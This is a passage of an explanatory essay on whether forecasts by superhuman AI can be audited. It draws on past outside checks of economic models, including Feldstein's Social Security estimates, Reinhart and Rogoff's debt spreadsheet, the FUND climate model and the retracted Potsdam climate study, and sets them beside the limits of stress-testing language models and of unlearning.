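# Can superhuman AI forecasts be audited when no outside team can replicate them?

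## What it means to audit a forecast

Auditing a forecast means having someone outside the team that made it check it for errors before anyone acts on it. Governments rely on forecasts of what their policies will do to jobs, prices and budgets, and many of these forecasts come from economic models. Outside researchers have found serious mistakes in such models, usually by obtaining the data and code and working through them again. That method requires outsiders who can redo the work. It would fail for a superhuman forecaster, meaning an AI system that is reliably more accurate than the best human forecasters and whose forecasts they cannot reconstruct. AI has roughly caught up with the best humans but has not clearly passed them. The economics writer Tim Harford, in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (2026), reports that the best AI forecasters score 68.8 points on a public test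 called ForecastBench, compared with 68.9 for the typical "superforecaster", a person with a proven record of accurate forecasts.

### Economic models and their forecasts

An economic model is a set of equations that turns data and assumptions about an economy into figures, which governments and legislatures can use to make policy decisions. The US Congress has its own forecasting agency, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), whose models range from spreadsheet calculations to large simulations. According to *An Introduction to the Congressional Budget Office* (2026), the CBO's staff of about 270 publishes around a thousand cost estimates a year, most of them showing how a bill would change federal spending or revenue over the next five or ten years. The estimates are advisory, but Congress can use them to enforce its budget rules, so a mistake in one can help or hurt a bill.

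Forecasts come in several forms. A point forecast is a single number, such as employment of 10.1 million at the end of next year. A probability forecast gives the chance of an event, such as a 30% chance that employment falls. A conditional forecast is a number or probability that applies only if a stated condition holds, for example that employment will rise by 120,000 if parliament cuts a tax.

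An auditor has to establish what a forecast claims before looking for faults in it. Many forecasts that matter for policy are conditional, even if they don't look it. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), for example, bases its budget projections on the assumption that current laws will generally stay in place. It has warned that comparing its economic projections with other forecasters' can mislead anyone who overlooks this assumption. If Congress passes a large spending bill and the deficit then exceeds the projection, CBO has not necessarily made an error. Even if the law doesn't change, a good point forecast will usually miss by some amount, because CBO aims for the middle of the range of likely outcomes.

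### Four ways to check a model

Suppose a finance ministry wants to know how many jobs a cut in payroll tax would create. Its economists collect records of twenty past tax changes in the country's regions. From these they estimate that employment rises by 0.6% for every 1% fall in the cost of employing someone. The planned cut lowers that cost by 2%, and ten million people have jobs, so the model's forecast is

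10,000,000 × 0.02 × 0.6 = 120,000 new jobs.

An outsider who runs the ministry's code on the ministry's data is doing a rerun. If the result is 120,000 again, the published number did come from the model. Reruns often fail. Dreber and Johannesson (2023), in *A Framework for Evaluating Reproducibility and Replicability in Economics*, describe a 1986 attempt in which three researchers sought the data and code behind 54 macroeconomics papers. They obtained both for nine papers and could reproduce the results of two. Even a successful rerun doesn't show that the code is correct, because it repeats any mistake the code contains.

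A stress test changes an input or an assumption to see how far the result moves. Suppose the outsider drops one region, where a car factory happened to open in the year of the tax cut. The estimate falls from 0.6 to 0.2, and the forecast falls with it to 40,000 jobs. The ministry's arithmetic was correct, but its forecast depended on one factory. Published research is often fragile in this way. When Brodeur, Mikola and colleagues (2026) reanalysed published studies in *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research*, 72% of the statistically significant estimates (those too large to put down easily to chance) stayed significant and kept their direction. Outsiders can also abuse stress tests, because anyone who tries enough changes will find one that breaks almost any result. In *A Protocol for Structured Robustness Reproductions and Replicability Assessments*,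 Ankel-Peters, Brodeur and colleagues encourage replicators to choose their tests in advance.

In a reconstruction, an outsider independently rebuilds the model from a description and the evidence. A second team reads the ministry's paper, obtains the raw employment records and writes its own code without looking at the original. It gets an estimate of 0.4, which implies 80,000 jobs. The two teams then compare their work step by step and discover that the ministry's code counted anyone who changed employer after a tax cut as two workers, an error that rerunning the code would not have exposed. Reconstruction works because two teams working separately are unlikely to make the same mistake, so they can look for errors where their work disagrees. A reconstruction can also fail to reproduce most of the original results. Dreber and Johannesson describe a case in which researchers tried to rebuild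 the results of four prominent papers on short-selling rules and succeeded with between 0% and 9% of the results in each.

In replication on new data, the outsider applies the same method to a neighbouring country's tax cut instead of using the ministry's records, or tests the same idea with a different method. If the neighbour's cut created no jobs, the ministry's calculations may still be correct, because the two countries may differ. For a forecast, the most informative new data come from the outcome, which is known too late to help with the decision.

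The terminology is unsettled. Dreber and Johannesson call the three checks on the original data computational, robustness and recreate reproducibility, and keep "replicability" for checks that use new data.

### When a check counts as an audit

An audit is a check by an outsider who does not trust the forecaster and who has a real chance of finding an error that matters before anyone acts on the forecast. A reviewer who accepts the ministry's word that its data are sound will miss a deception, and a rerun alone is unlikely to reveal the double-counted workers. An error that moves the forecast from 120,000 jobs to 119,000 does not matter, because it would not change anybody's vote, but one that moves it to 40,000 might. An investigation that starts after the tax cut comes too late to be an audit.

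Audits can require different degrees of distrust. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose outside audits of AI companies' safety and security claims, graded on four levels by how much the auditor takes on trust. They judge the top two levels not yet feasible, including the highest, at which the auditor can rule out significant deception by the company.

Publishing a model gives outsiders something to examine, but they may still be unable to find its mistakes. The Congressional Budget Office posts data, code and documentation for some of its models when practicable, including one that estimates how taxes affect the incentive to invest. For its model of long-run growth, it provides an overview. A company could publish all the billions of numbers inside an AI model without anyone being able to identify the bad assumption. Audits also don't require publication.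 Brundage and colleagues cite independent auditors in other industries, who inspect confidential records and publish only their conclusions.

Explanations fall short in a different way, because they can be sound without justifying the exact probability. The blog post *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* on Astral Codex Ten describes a July 2026 test in which an AI forecaster built by the company FutureSearch estimated the probability that the rate of common colds in the United States would halve by 2040. After five minutes, and for $8, the system returned 7%, with four groups of reasons and 212 sources. The reasons are sensible. For instance, more than 200 viruses cause colds, and fifty years of vaccine research have failed. An outsider could look up every source and might catch a false one, but the same reasons could accompany a forecast of 15%. Harford observes that human experts and language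 models are both good at justifying themselves plausibly. A rival company's AI gave 8.8% and a human superforecaster gave 5 to 10%, which is mildly reassuring, though all three could share a blind spot.

Accuracy is also different from auditability. Even the most accurate forecaster is sometimes wrong, and its average accuracy doesn't show which forecasts are wrong. The ministry's small model is probably much less accurate than a superhuman forecaster would be, but it is far easier to audit. A minister might reasonably prefer the more accurate forecaster anyway, but would then be taking its forecasts on trust.

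### Lacking access and lacking ability

Outsiders may be unable to replicate a forecast because they lack access. The company may keep its model closed, the forecast may draw on private data such as tax records, or the thousands of runs needed for a thorough stress test may cost more than the outsiders can afford. Contracts, laws and money can solve these problems. For example, Brundage and colleagues suggest that part of an audit team could see the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict nondisclosure agreement.

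Even with full access, outsiders may lack the ability to audit a forecast. Philosophers who study computer simulation call this problem epistemic opacity. Paul Humphreys defines a process as opaque to a person who does not know all the elements of it that matter for knowledge. In *Grounds for Trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) treat those elements as steps in a justification and distinguish two ways a person can fail to know them. The person may never reach the steps, perhaps because the computer generates and discards them too quickly, or may have every step but too little time to check them all. A process is "essentially" opaque to humans when human limits make it impossible to reach and check all the steps.

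Julian Newman, whom Durán and Formanek discuss, thinks such opacity is avoidable. He regards it as a symptom of poor engineering, since well-designed software comes in modules that people can inspect and correct. Durán and Formanek answer that good engineering also hides detail on purpose. Newman's view seems right for a model like the ministry's, but it is much less convincing for a modern AI system, because training sets the system's internal numbers and no engineer has divided its reasoning into parts that people can inspect. Alvarado (2021) argues in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity* that some opacity in machine learning does not come from the observer's limitations, which would mean that more skilled auditors could not remove it.

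Suppose a superhuman forecaster predicts 30,000 jobs from the tax cut. The outsiders have the model itself and every document it used, so they can rerun it and stress-test it, but their own best reconstruction comes to 80,000. In the ministry case, both teams responded to a gap like that by looking for a bug, and they found one. Here the most likely explanation is that the AI picked up something the outsiders missed, since it is the better forecaster. Occasionally the AI will be the one at fault, but the outsiders can't tell when.

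Durán and Formanek argue that people can be justified in believing a result they cannot check step by step if a reliable process produced it. They count testing, robustness analysis, a history of successes and failures, and expert knowledge as evidence of reliability. Such evidence is a good basis for deciding whether to trust a forecaster in general, but it is much less useful for finding a mistake in a particular forecast.

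### Why proofs are easier to check than forecasts

People can verify mathematical work they could not have done themselves. In September 2026 OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents spent 88 hours searching and exchanged 2.7 million messages. Another AI then took 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs, and verify it. Lean checks that each line follows from earlier lines by fixed rules. Anyone can run that check on the published files, as The Next Web points out in *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*. Nobody has to take the company's word for the mathematics or repeat the search, which one OpenAI researcher estimated cost several million dollars.

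The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, is a more extreme case. The mathematician Levent Alpöge found it with Anthropic's Claude and released it in November 2026 as about 17 million lines of Lean. He did not publish the prose version, which ran to more than 250,000 pages. The community that maintains Lean and its mathematical library confirmed the proof within a day. *“AI攻克黎曼猜想”获Lean数学社区认证* (2026), from the Chinese science news site 科学网, reports that dozens of researchers independently compiled the code and obtained identical proof files, and that several separately written checking programs accepted the result. The community also confirmed that the theorem in the code was the standard statement of the hypothesis. People still have to do that last check because Lean cannot check whether a formal statement is the one mathematicians meant,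 as Quanta Magazine notes in *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. But the statement is short, and experts can read it without understanding the 17 million lines.

In both cases checking was far easier than finding, because a proof contains everything needed to check it, which a forecast does not. Lean could help the finance ministry a little. Its inventor began it in 2013 as a tool for proving computer code correct, according to *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) on the blog Computational Complexity. In principle, it could prove that the ministry's program does what its equations require, but not that employers will respond to the next tax cut as they did to the last twenty. The evidence for a forecast makes some outcomes more likely than others, and no set of fixed rules leads from 212 sources to 7%.

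The outcome cannot prove that a forecast was correct either. Suppose the AI gives a 30% chance that the tax cut will create more than 100,000 jobs, the ministry gives 60%, and the jobs appear. Events with a 30% chance happen three times in ten, so the AI's figure may have been exactly right. The result was twice as likely under the ministry's figure as under the AI's (0.6 divided by 0.3). An observer who was sure that one of the two figures was correct, and who initially found them equally credible, should still give the AI's figure a one-in-three chance of being correct.

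## Errors that outside teams found in economic models

In four well-known cases, outsiders found mistakes in economic research that mattered for policy. One case concerns the effect of public pensions on saving, another the effect of government debt on growth, and two the cost of climate change. Each time, the outsiders had specific material to check, such as a method they could program themselves, a spreadsheet or a set of data. All four checks came after the results had entered policy debates, so none was an audit in the strict sense. The cases also show that much can remain in dispute after someone finds an error.

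### Social Security and private saving

In 1974 the economist Martin Feldstein estimated that Social Security, the US public pension system, had cut personal saving in half. People who expect a public pension have less reason to save for old age. Social Security mostly spends their contributions on benefits for current retirees, rather than investing them as a private pension fund would, so nothing makes up for the missing savings. Less saving leads to less investment and eventually to lower national income. Feldstein's estimate was relevant to how Congress should finance pensions, at a time of concern about low saving and slow productivity growth.

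Theory could not settle the matter, because a public pension also encourages people to retire earlier, which gives them more years of retirement to save for. Feldstein turned to annual US data from 1929 to 1971, leaving out the years around the Second World War. In simplified form, he fitted the equation

consumption = a + b × income + c × ordinary wealth + d × Social Security wealth.

"Social Security wealth" is the present value of the benefits that people expect to receive. For each extra dollar of it, people spend d more dollars rather than saving them. Feldstein estimated d at 0.021, or about two cents per dollar, with a standard error (a measure of imprecision) of 0.006. Even two cents per dollar adds up to a large amount, because Social Security wealth came to well over a trillion dollars.

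No statistical office publishes a figure for Social Security wealth. Feldstein used a computer program that calculated it for each year from the benefit rules, the age structure of the population, employment patterns and death rates. Dean Leimer and Selig Lesnoy, two economists at the Social Security Administration, tried to construct the same series and found that his was wrong. Lesnoy and Leimer explain in *Social Security and Private Saving* (1985) that the program mishandled a 1956 change in widows' benefits. The series grew too fast after 1957, and by 1974 it was 37% too high. Six years after the original paper, Feldstein acknowledged the mistake in *Social Security, Induced Retirement, and Aggregate Capital Accumulation* (1980) and attributed it to a loop in the program that failed to reset its starting value each year.

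The correction weakened the result considerably. For 1930 to 1974, d fell from 0.024 to 0.011, with a standard error just as large. If Social Security had no effect, chance alone would produce an estimate of that size about 30% of the time. When Lesnoy and Leimer used only 1947 to 1974, d became −0.060, which would mean that Social Security increases saving. They advised against taking the size of that figure seriously. It implied that without Social Security Americans would have saved $115 billion less in 1974, when they saved only $73 billion.

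Feldstein defended his finding in his reply. For his original period, which ended in 1971, the corrected estimate was 0.015. That still implied that Social Security had reduced personal saving in 1971 by $25 billion. Feldstein put this at 44% of the $57 billion that people actually saved. It is 30% of the $82 billion they would have saved without the programme.

Feldstein blamed the weaker result for later years on a different omission. The corrected series left out a 1972 law that raised benefits by 20% and linked them to prices. When he raised the series by 20% from 1972 onwards, the estimate for the years up to 1976 rose from 0.002 to 0.018. He also attributed the negative estimates for the postwar years to the missing law. But Lesnoy and Leimer got −0.057 from data that stopped in 1971, before the law existed, so its omission could not explain that estimate. They also found that the latest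 revisions to the national income figures reduced Feldstein's 0.018 to 0.014, which was no longer statistically significant.

By this stage the two sides were arguing about what workers expected Congress to do about their pensions, which nobody had measured. Lesnoy and Leimer tried five assumptions, ranging from workers expecting the current ratio of benefits to incomes to last forever to workers foreseeing the future perfectly. With the rest of Feldstein's method unchanged, the estimated cut in 1971 saving ranged from nothing to 20%. With their own method, the results ranged from a 3% cut to a 21% increase. None of these estimates was statistically distinguishable from zero, though Lesnoy and Leimer accepted that the data could not rule out a large effect. Finding the bug had removed the best evidence for Feldstein's claim but had not shown that the claim was false.

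### Government debt and growth

In 2010 Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff published a paper comparing economic growth at four levels of government debt. They reported that in 20 advanced economies between 1946 and 2009, growth averaged about 3 to 4% a year when debt was below 90% of GDP, and −0.1% when it was higher. Governments were then deciding how quickly to cut their deficits after the financial crisis. *Does high public debt consistently stifle economic growth?* (Herndon, Ash and Pollin, 2013) documents how widely politicians used Reinhart and Rogoff's paper. It was the only evidence on how high debt affects growth in the 2013 budget plan of the Republican congressman Paul Ryan, which the US House of Representatives passed. The British finance minister, George Osborne, and the European Commission's leading economic official, Olli Rehn, also cited Reinhart and Rogoff's work.

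Reinhart and Rogoff had posted their country data online, but had not said exactly which series, years and methods the paper used. Herndon and colleagues, at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, could not reproduce the results from it. The economist Dean Baker had asked for the paper's data in 2010. According to Rogoff's *FAQ on Herndon, Ash and Pollin's Critique* (2013, with a note added in 2015), Reinhart did not answer because Baker's email was insulting. Rogoff also points out that the journal did not then require such papers to come with data. The pair sent Herndon and colleagues their working spreadsheet on 4 April 2013, and the critique was online eleven days later, so most of the three-year delay was spent waiting for the file.

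The spreadsheet contained a formula that averaged rows 30 to 44 when it should have averaged rows 30 to 49. It left out the first five countries in the alphabet: Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada and Denmark. For the high-debt group only Belgium's absence made a difference. Austria and Denmark never had debts above 90% of GDP in the period, and Reinhart and Rogoff had separately excluded the years in which Australia and Canada did. That left Greece, the United Kingdom, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the United States and New Zealand, whose average growth rates in their high-debt years were, in that order,

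(2.9 + 2.4 + 2.4 + 1.0 + 0.7 − 2.0 − 7.9) ÷ 7 = −0.1%.

Adding Belgium, at 2.6%, raises the average from −0.1% to 0.3%, an increase of about 0.3 percentage points before rounding. In *Errata*, Reinhart and Rogoff (2013) accepted the mistake and gave the same figure for its effect. The spreadsheet error therefore accounts for only a small part of the difference between −0.1% and the 2.2% that Herndon and colleagues calculated.

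New Zealand accounts for much more. Its debt was above 90% of GDP in five years of the period. Growth was 7.7%, 11.9%, −9.9% and 10.8% in 1946 to 1949 and −7.6% in 1951, an average of 2.6%. Reinhart and Rogoff's calculation used only 1951, and a copying error changed −7.6 to −7.9. Replacing −7.9 with 2.6 adds 10.5 to the sum above, which raises the seven-country average by 1.5 points.

One year in New Zealand could matter so much because of the way the authors took the average. They first averaged each country's high-debt years and then averaged the countries, so New Zealand's single year counted as much as the United Kingdom's nineteen. Herndon and colleagues gave every year in every country equal weight. They also worked out what each error or choice does separately and in combination:

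| Departures from the full data with equal weight for every year | Average growth with debt above 90% of GDP |
|---|---|
| None | 2.2% |
| Spreadsheet error | 1.9% |
| Omitted years | 1.9% |
| Equal weight for every country | 1.9% |
| Omitted years and equal weight for every country | 0.3% |
| Spreadsheet error, omitted years and equal weight for every country | 0.0% |
| All of these and the copying slip | −0.1% |

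Omitting the years lowers the average by 0.3 points, as does weighting by country, but doing both lowers it by 1.9. The omission leaves only one terrible year for New Zealand, and the weighting then counts that year as much as all the years from any other country.

It is harder to say whether these choices were mistakes. Herndon and colleagues object that Reinhart and Rogoff never explained the omissions, and that they dropped postwar booms in three countries while keeping America's postwar slump. Herndon and colleagues are more cautious about the weighting. Nineteen consecutive years in one country are not nineteen independent pieces of evidence, so there is a case for giving the United Kingdom less than nineteen times New Zealand's weight. Rogoff replies that weighting by country is normal in international finance for this reason, and that he and Reinhart left out observations whose quality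 they still doubted.

New Zealand's data were doubtful. Its official GDP statistics begin only in 1955. The series Reinhart and Rogoff originally used shows a slump in 1951, but another historical series shows a boom of about 14 to 16% that year and the slump in 1952. The 1951 figure, which did the most to produce the average of −0.1%, may therefore have the wrong sign. In their *Errata*, Reinhart and Rogoff restored two of New Zealand's missing years and got an average of 1.0% with the original series and 2.0% with the other.

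Rogoff maintains that the main finding still holds. The 2010 paper also reported medians, which he and Reinhart preferred, and the median for high-debt countries was 1.6%. Their longer paper from 2012 put the average at 2.3%, almost the same as their critics' figure. The critics also found slower growth at high debt, at 2.2% compared with 3.2% in the group just below, but no collapse at 90%. Rogoff says that he and Reinhart never meant 90% as a point where growth suddenly drops, but a politician who read "−0.1%" could easily have taken it that way.

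### The FUND climate model

The social cost of carbon is an estimate, in dollars, of the harm done by one extra ton of carbon dioxide. The US government has used it to weigh the costs and benefits of regulations. In 2009 a group of federal agencies put it at $21, using three models of the climate and the economy. One of these was FUND, developed by the economists Richard Tol and David Anthoff. Ackerman and Munitz (2011) reported in *Climate damages in the FUND model* that FUND's own central estimate was $6 under the government's assumptions.

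To find out why FUND's estimate was so low, Ackerman and Munitz added switches to the software that turned its features on and off one at a time, which gave them a separate estimate for each of 15 kinds of damage. *Climate damages in the FUND model* (Ackerman and Munitz, 2012), the journal version, also describes this analysis. In FUND's projections, climate change was good for farming, and this gain cancelled out most of the harm in the other categories. The gain came mainly from carbon dioxide's effect as a fertiliser, since many plants grow faster when the air contains more of it, and this outweighed a moderate loss from higher temperatures. In their 2011 version, Ackerman and Munitz argued that the research behind the farming estimates was out of date and too optimistic.

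They also found an equation in the farming part of the model that could come close to dividing by zero. Analysts often run such a model thousands of times, with randomly chosen values for its uncertain inputs, and average the results, so a single extreme run can distort the average. Suppose a damage figure is 10 divided by some quantity, and the quantity is 1 in 999 runs and 0.0001 in the thousandth. The first 999 runs each give 10 and the last gives 100,000, so the average is about 110, and 100 of that comes from the last run. An equation with this weakness needs repair, but the weakness doesn't show how far off the government's $21 was.

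Tol (2016), in *Debating climate economics*, rejected a later critique by the same pair. He wrote that their concerns were not new, that they had drawn attention to FUND's strengths rather than its weaknesses, and that they were repeating old mistakes. But he ended with a few improvements to FUND that their criticism had prompted.

The first critique came about two years after the government had used the model, and it did not produce an agreed replacement for FUND's $6 estimate. Any programmer could recognise the near-zero division as a fault, but the program was calculating the benefit to farming as its designers intended. The switches showed that FUND's low estimate depended heavily on one assumption about crops, and from there the argument was about plant science. A policymaker who knew only the $6 figure would not have known that it depended on a view about fertilisation.

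### Climate damages and Uzbekistan

In April 2024 *Nature* published a forecast by Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research. They used past records to estimate how temperature and rainfall affect economic growth in regions within countries, then projected those effects into the future. They forecast that world income in 2050 would be 19% lower than it would have been without climate change. If emissions stayed high, the loss would reach 62% by 2100, about three times the loss estimated in earlier studies.

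The US government and the World Bank used the study's analysis and data in financial planning, according to the Daily Herald's *This climate study made a big error* (2025). EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn't broken* reports that a network of central banks and financial supervisors had based its updated estimates of climate damage on the paper. One of *Nature*'s anonymous reviewers had found the results hard to believe because they were so large. The reviewer admitted that this reaction was subjective and approved the paper after an exchange with the authors.

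The Potsdam team made its data and code public. The current archive is *Data and code for "The economic commitment of climate change"* (2025). Solomon Hsiang of Stanford University and two graduate students, Tom Bearpark and Dylan Hogan, reran the analysis, leaving out a different country each time. Nearly every omission made little difference, but leaving out Uzbekistan reduced the projected loss by 2050 from 19% to 6%, and the loss by 2100 from 62% to 23%.

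They only then looked closely at the figures for Uzbekistan. As the Daily Herald reports, the data showed the country's GDP falling by almost 90% in 2000 and rising by more than 90% in some regions in 2010. World Bank figures for the past 40 years range from a 0.2% fall to 7.7% growth. Hsiang remarked that nobody would expect such a small country to have so much influence on so large a dataset. It can because standard statistical methods fit a model by minimising the sum of squared errors. Missing one observation by 90 percentage points adds as much to that sum as missing 900 observations by 3 points each, so the fitted model shifts towards the extreme case.

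The Potsdam Institute's *Questions and answers about Nature study on economic damages* (2025) traces the error to a currency conversion. The figures for 1995 to 1999 used market exchange rates instead of rates that adjust for local prices. Data from 2000 onwards came from a different source, and joining the two series produced a huge false change in GDP.

The researchers thanked their critics and revised the analysis. They corrected the Uzbek data, removed growth figures calculated across two data sources and added a term for slow economic trends unrelated to climate. Their central estimate of the drop in global income fell slightly, from 18.8% to 17.4%, and the likely range widened from 11–29% to 6–31%. They also lowered the chance that climate damage would cost more than building resilience by mid-century from 99% to 91%, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Researchers slightly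 lower study's estimate of drop in global income* (2025).

The outsiders' check gave 6% and the authors' correction gave 17.4%. Leaving a country out tests how much the result depends on it, whereas correcting its data shows what the result should have been. But the authors also changed their method, so 17.4% is not the effect of the data fix alone. Hsiang accused them of altering the experiment to get the answer they wanted. The Potsdam Institute says that every change responded to a point the critics had raised, and that without Uzbekistan the revised estimate stays within its main range of uncertainty. To tell who is right, somebody would have to make the changes one at a time, as Herndon and colleagues did with the debt figures, and judge whether each would have been reasonable in the original paper.

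A second critique could be more damaging. Schötz (2025), in *Spatial correlation in economic analysis of climate change*, argues that the study underestimated its uncertainty because it treated neighbouring regions as independent evidence. Ten provinces of one country that go through the same recession in the same hot year provide something closer to one observation than ten. He told Retraction Watch (2025) that the revised analysis doesn't solve the problem, because it allows for links only between regions up to 500 kilometres apart, and more distant regions in the same economic zone can also rise and fall together. The original team replies that the links weaken with distance. According to Schötz, a proper correction leaves the original results statistically insignificant. Dropping countries one by one would not have revealed this flaw, because it affects the whole dataset.

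*Nature* published the retraction on 3 December 2025, nearly twenty months after the paper and four months after the first critique. The authors agreed that the changes were too large for an ordinary correction. In the Potsdam Institute's *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025), they took responsibility for the oversight and said they would submit a new version for peer review. By then, other publications had cited the paper 168 times, according to Retraction Watch.

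### How often replication succeeds

Economists know about these cases because the outsiders succeeded, so the cases can't show how often outsiders succeed. Projects that try to reproduce many papers give a better idea. In a 1986 attempt, William Dewald, Jerry Thursby and Richard Anderson reproduced two macroeconomics papers out of 54. They concluded that accidental errors in published articles were common.

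In *Is Economics Research Replicable?* (2015), Andrew Chang and Phillip Li repeated the exercise on newer papers. They tried to reproduce the main results of 67 papers from 13 respected journals, using the authors' own data and code. They succeeded with 22 (33%) without contacting the authors. After excluding eight papers that used confidential data or software they didn't have, and asking the remaining authors for help, they reproduced 29 of 59 (49%). They obtained the data and code for 29 of the 35 papers in journals that required authors to supply them, compared with 11 of 26 in journals that did not.

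The Institute for Replication, a network that organises teams to recheck published studies, has reported much higher reproduction rates. Brodeur and colleagues' finding that 72% of significant estimates survived reanalysis comes from its mass project. An earlier version of their study, *Mass Reproducibility and Replicability* (2024), covered 110 papers from leading economics and political science journals. The teams fully reproduced more than 85% of the results from the authors' files, but they found coding errors in about a quarter of the studies, not counting trivial problems such as missing software packages.

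Better access explains much of the improvement in reproduction rates since 1986, when most attempts failed because the researchers never received usable files. But at least about a tenth of the studies reproduced perfectly despite containing a coding error, even assuming that every study that failed to reproduce also contained one. Many such errors are harmless. The missing rows in Reinhart and Rogoff's spreadsheet moved one average by 0.3 points. A choice about weights, which looked defensible and would not be counted as a coding error, helped to move it much further.

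### What replication misses

Replication compares one team's work with another's, so it tends to miss assumptions they share. Herndon and colleagues followed Reinhart and Rogoff in assuming that high debt slows growth, an assumption that appears nowhere in the spreadsheet. Slow growth can also raise debt, because a recession reduces tax revenue and increases public spending. If that explains the pattern, a finance minister could not use even a perfectly calculated 2.2% to judge whether cutting debt would speed up growth. Rogoff answers that periods of high debt usually last for decades, much longer than recessions, but this argument comes from his later research and the replication did not test it.

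Studies can also agree or disagree for reasons unrelated to whether the original claim is true. Between 1974 and 1979, the economists Alicia Munnell, Robert Barro and Michael Darby each published tests of whether Social Security reduces saving. They used different equations and reached different conclusions, but all three used Feldstein's faulty series, so their tests were less independent than they appeared. Lesnoy and Leimer judged that the published results were no longer meaningful. None of the three economists had exposed the bug, which was found only when somebody tried to rebuild the series.

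Economic models can also leave out whole categories of harm. The Regulatory Review's *Economists Still Agree on Climate Change* (2026) points out that one common method of projecting climate damage ignores sea level rise and deaths caused by climate change, while another ignores deaths from wildfire smoke and the effect of climate change on economic growth. An outside team that reproduced either method perfectly would also reproduce its gaps. The article recommends that banks and governments consult a range of projections instead of a single study, which should help when different methods have different gaps.

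A range of projections offers less protection against an assumption that they all share. Forecasts based on past weather and growth have to assume that economies will respond to future heat roughly as they responded to earlier hot years. Economies could adapt better than that, or do much worse once temperatures exceed the recorded range. Hsiang's team showed that the Potsdam forecast depended on data from Uzbekistan, but the team's own figures of 6% and 23% come from the same kind of extrapolation as the forecast's original 19% and 62%.

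## Which parts of replication survive when nobody can rebuild the forecast

The history of outside checks on economic models suggests a pessimistic argument about superhuman forecasters:

1. Replication catches errors because an outsider produces the number again independently and compares the two results.
2. Nobody outside can independently produce a superhuman forecaster's numbers.
3. Therefore no outsider can audit one.

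The four economic cases only partly support the first premise, which is a claim about how outsiders have found errors. The second premise is true by definition.

Reconstruction was decisive in only one of these cases, when Leimer and Lesnoy rebuilt a data series used in Feldstein's model. Herndon and colleagues needed Reinhart and Rogoff's spreadsheet, Ackerman and Munitz worked in the FUND model's own software, and Hsiang's team ran a stress test.

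A better argument for pessimism is that outsiders could carry out most of the steps of replication on a superhuman forecaster and still not understand what they found. In every case above, somebody eventually saw something they could recognise as wrong: a loop that failed to reset, a formula that stopped at row 44, a divisor close to zero, an economy that shrank by 90% in a year. On this view, outsiders would find nothing so recognisable in the numbers inside a language model.

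That is true of some steps and false of others:

| Operation | What it demands of the auditor | Survives closed access? | Survives a forecaster beyond human understanding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obtaining the inputs | The data, documents and instructions behind the forecast | Partly: outsiders can look up public sources that the AI cites | Yes for documents, no for what the AI learned in training |
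| Rerunning | The same version, the same inputs and money for many runs | Partly: outsiders can buy runs but can't confirm the version | Yes |
| Reading the code | The code and the skill to follow it | No | Only for the ordinary software around the AI |
| Stress testing | Control over one input while the others stay fixed | Partly: outsiders can vary the question and the documents they supply | Partly: it shows that a forecast moved, but often not whether it should have |
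| Reconstruction | The evidence and enough skill to match the forecaster | Only if the evidence is public | No |
| Comparison with independent estimates | An estimate from different data or methods | Yes | Partly: a gap doesn't show which estimate is wrong |
| Public dispute with the authors | A specific objection and authors who have to answer it | Partly: the company can ignore outsiders | Partly: the authors can defend their data and software, but not the AI's judgement |

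### The software around the model

An AI forecasting system contains ordinary software as well as a language model. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at the investment firm Bridgewater. Several AI agents search the news separately, and each writes out its reasons and a probability. A supervisor agent looks for disagreements between them, runs more searches and produces a combined probability. Because language models tend to give probabilities too close to 50%, a formula then moves the result closer to 0% or 100%.

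People can read the code that runs the searches, passes results between agents and applies the formula. A bug that dropped the last five agents would be as visible there as the five missing countries were in Reinhart and Rogoff's spreadsheet. Auditors can also check the formula. For example, if it squares the odds and the supervisor's figure is 70%, the odds go from 2.33 (7 to 3) to 5.44, which is a probability of 84%. An auditor can confirm that arithmetic and ask how the company decided on squaring. But no human-readable code shows how the model got from news articles to 70%.

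### Dropping Uzbekistan from a language model

Suppose that in June 2025, before anyone had published a critique of the Potsdam study, a government asked an AI how much income the world would lose to climate change by 2050. The government gave it the Potsdam data, including the faulty Uzbek figures, and the AI answered 18%. An auditor now deletes Uzbekistan from the data and asks the AI the same question.

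When Hsiang's team deleted Uzbekistan's data from the original analysis, they removed its influence completely, because a regression calculates its estimates only from the rows in the file. A language model also draws on its weights, the internal numbers set during training, and its training text may well have included the *Nature* paper and news reports about it. The AI could answer 18% again because it had learned that the published answer was 19%. The auditor would then conclude that Uzbekistan made no difference, even though the error in its data had influenced the forecast through the published figure.

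None of the obvious remedies works well. The auditor can tell the AI to ignore the study but can't see whether it does. The developer could retrain the model without the study, but would have to find every text that repeats its result and pay for the training again. Cheaper "unlearning" methods adjust a trained model to remove particular knowledge. Deeb and Roger (2024) tested several in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* They retrained the adjusted models on some of the supposedly removed facts, then asked about others that nobody could guess from the first set. The models regained 88% of their original accuracy, so the unlearning had left most of the knowledge in place.

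Developers of AI forecasters have the same problem when they test a system on past events. Alur and colleagues point out that a model trained after the 2024 US presidential election may already know who won, and that search tools can leak later news to one trained earlier. They call it surprisingly hard to enforce a cutoff date, so they also tested on questions that were still open, whose answers no model could have learned. This test doesn't help an auditor who wants to remove a fact about the past.

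Adding information is easier than removing it. The auditor could give the AI the World Bank's figures and a note explaining that the Uzbek series is wrong, then see whether the forecast falls. If it doesn't, the government has a good reason to ask why. But the auditor must already suspect the Uzbek data, whereas Hsiang's team did not need to.

### Unstable runs and silent updates

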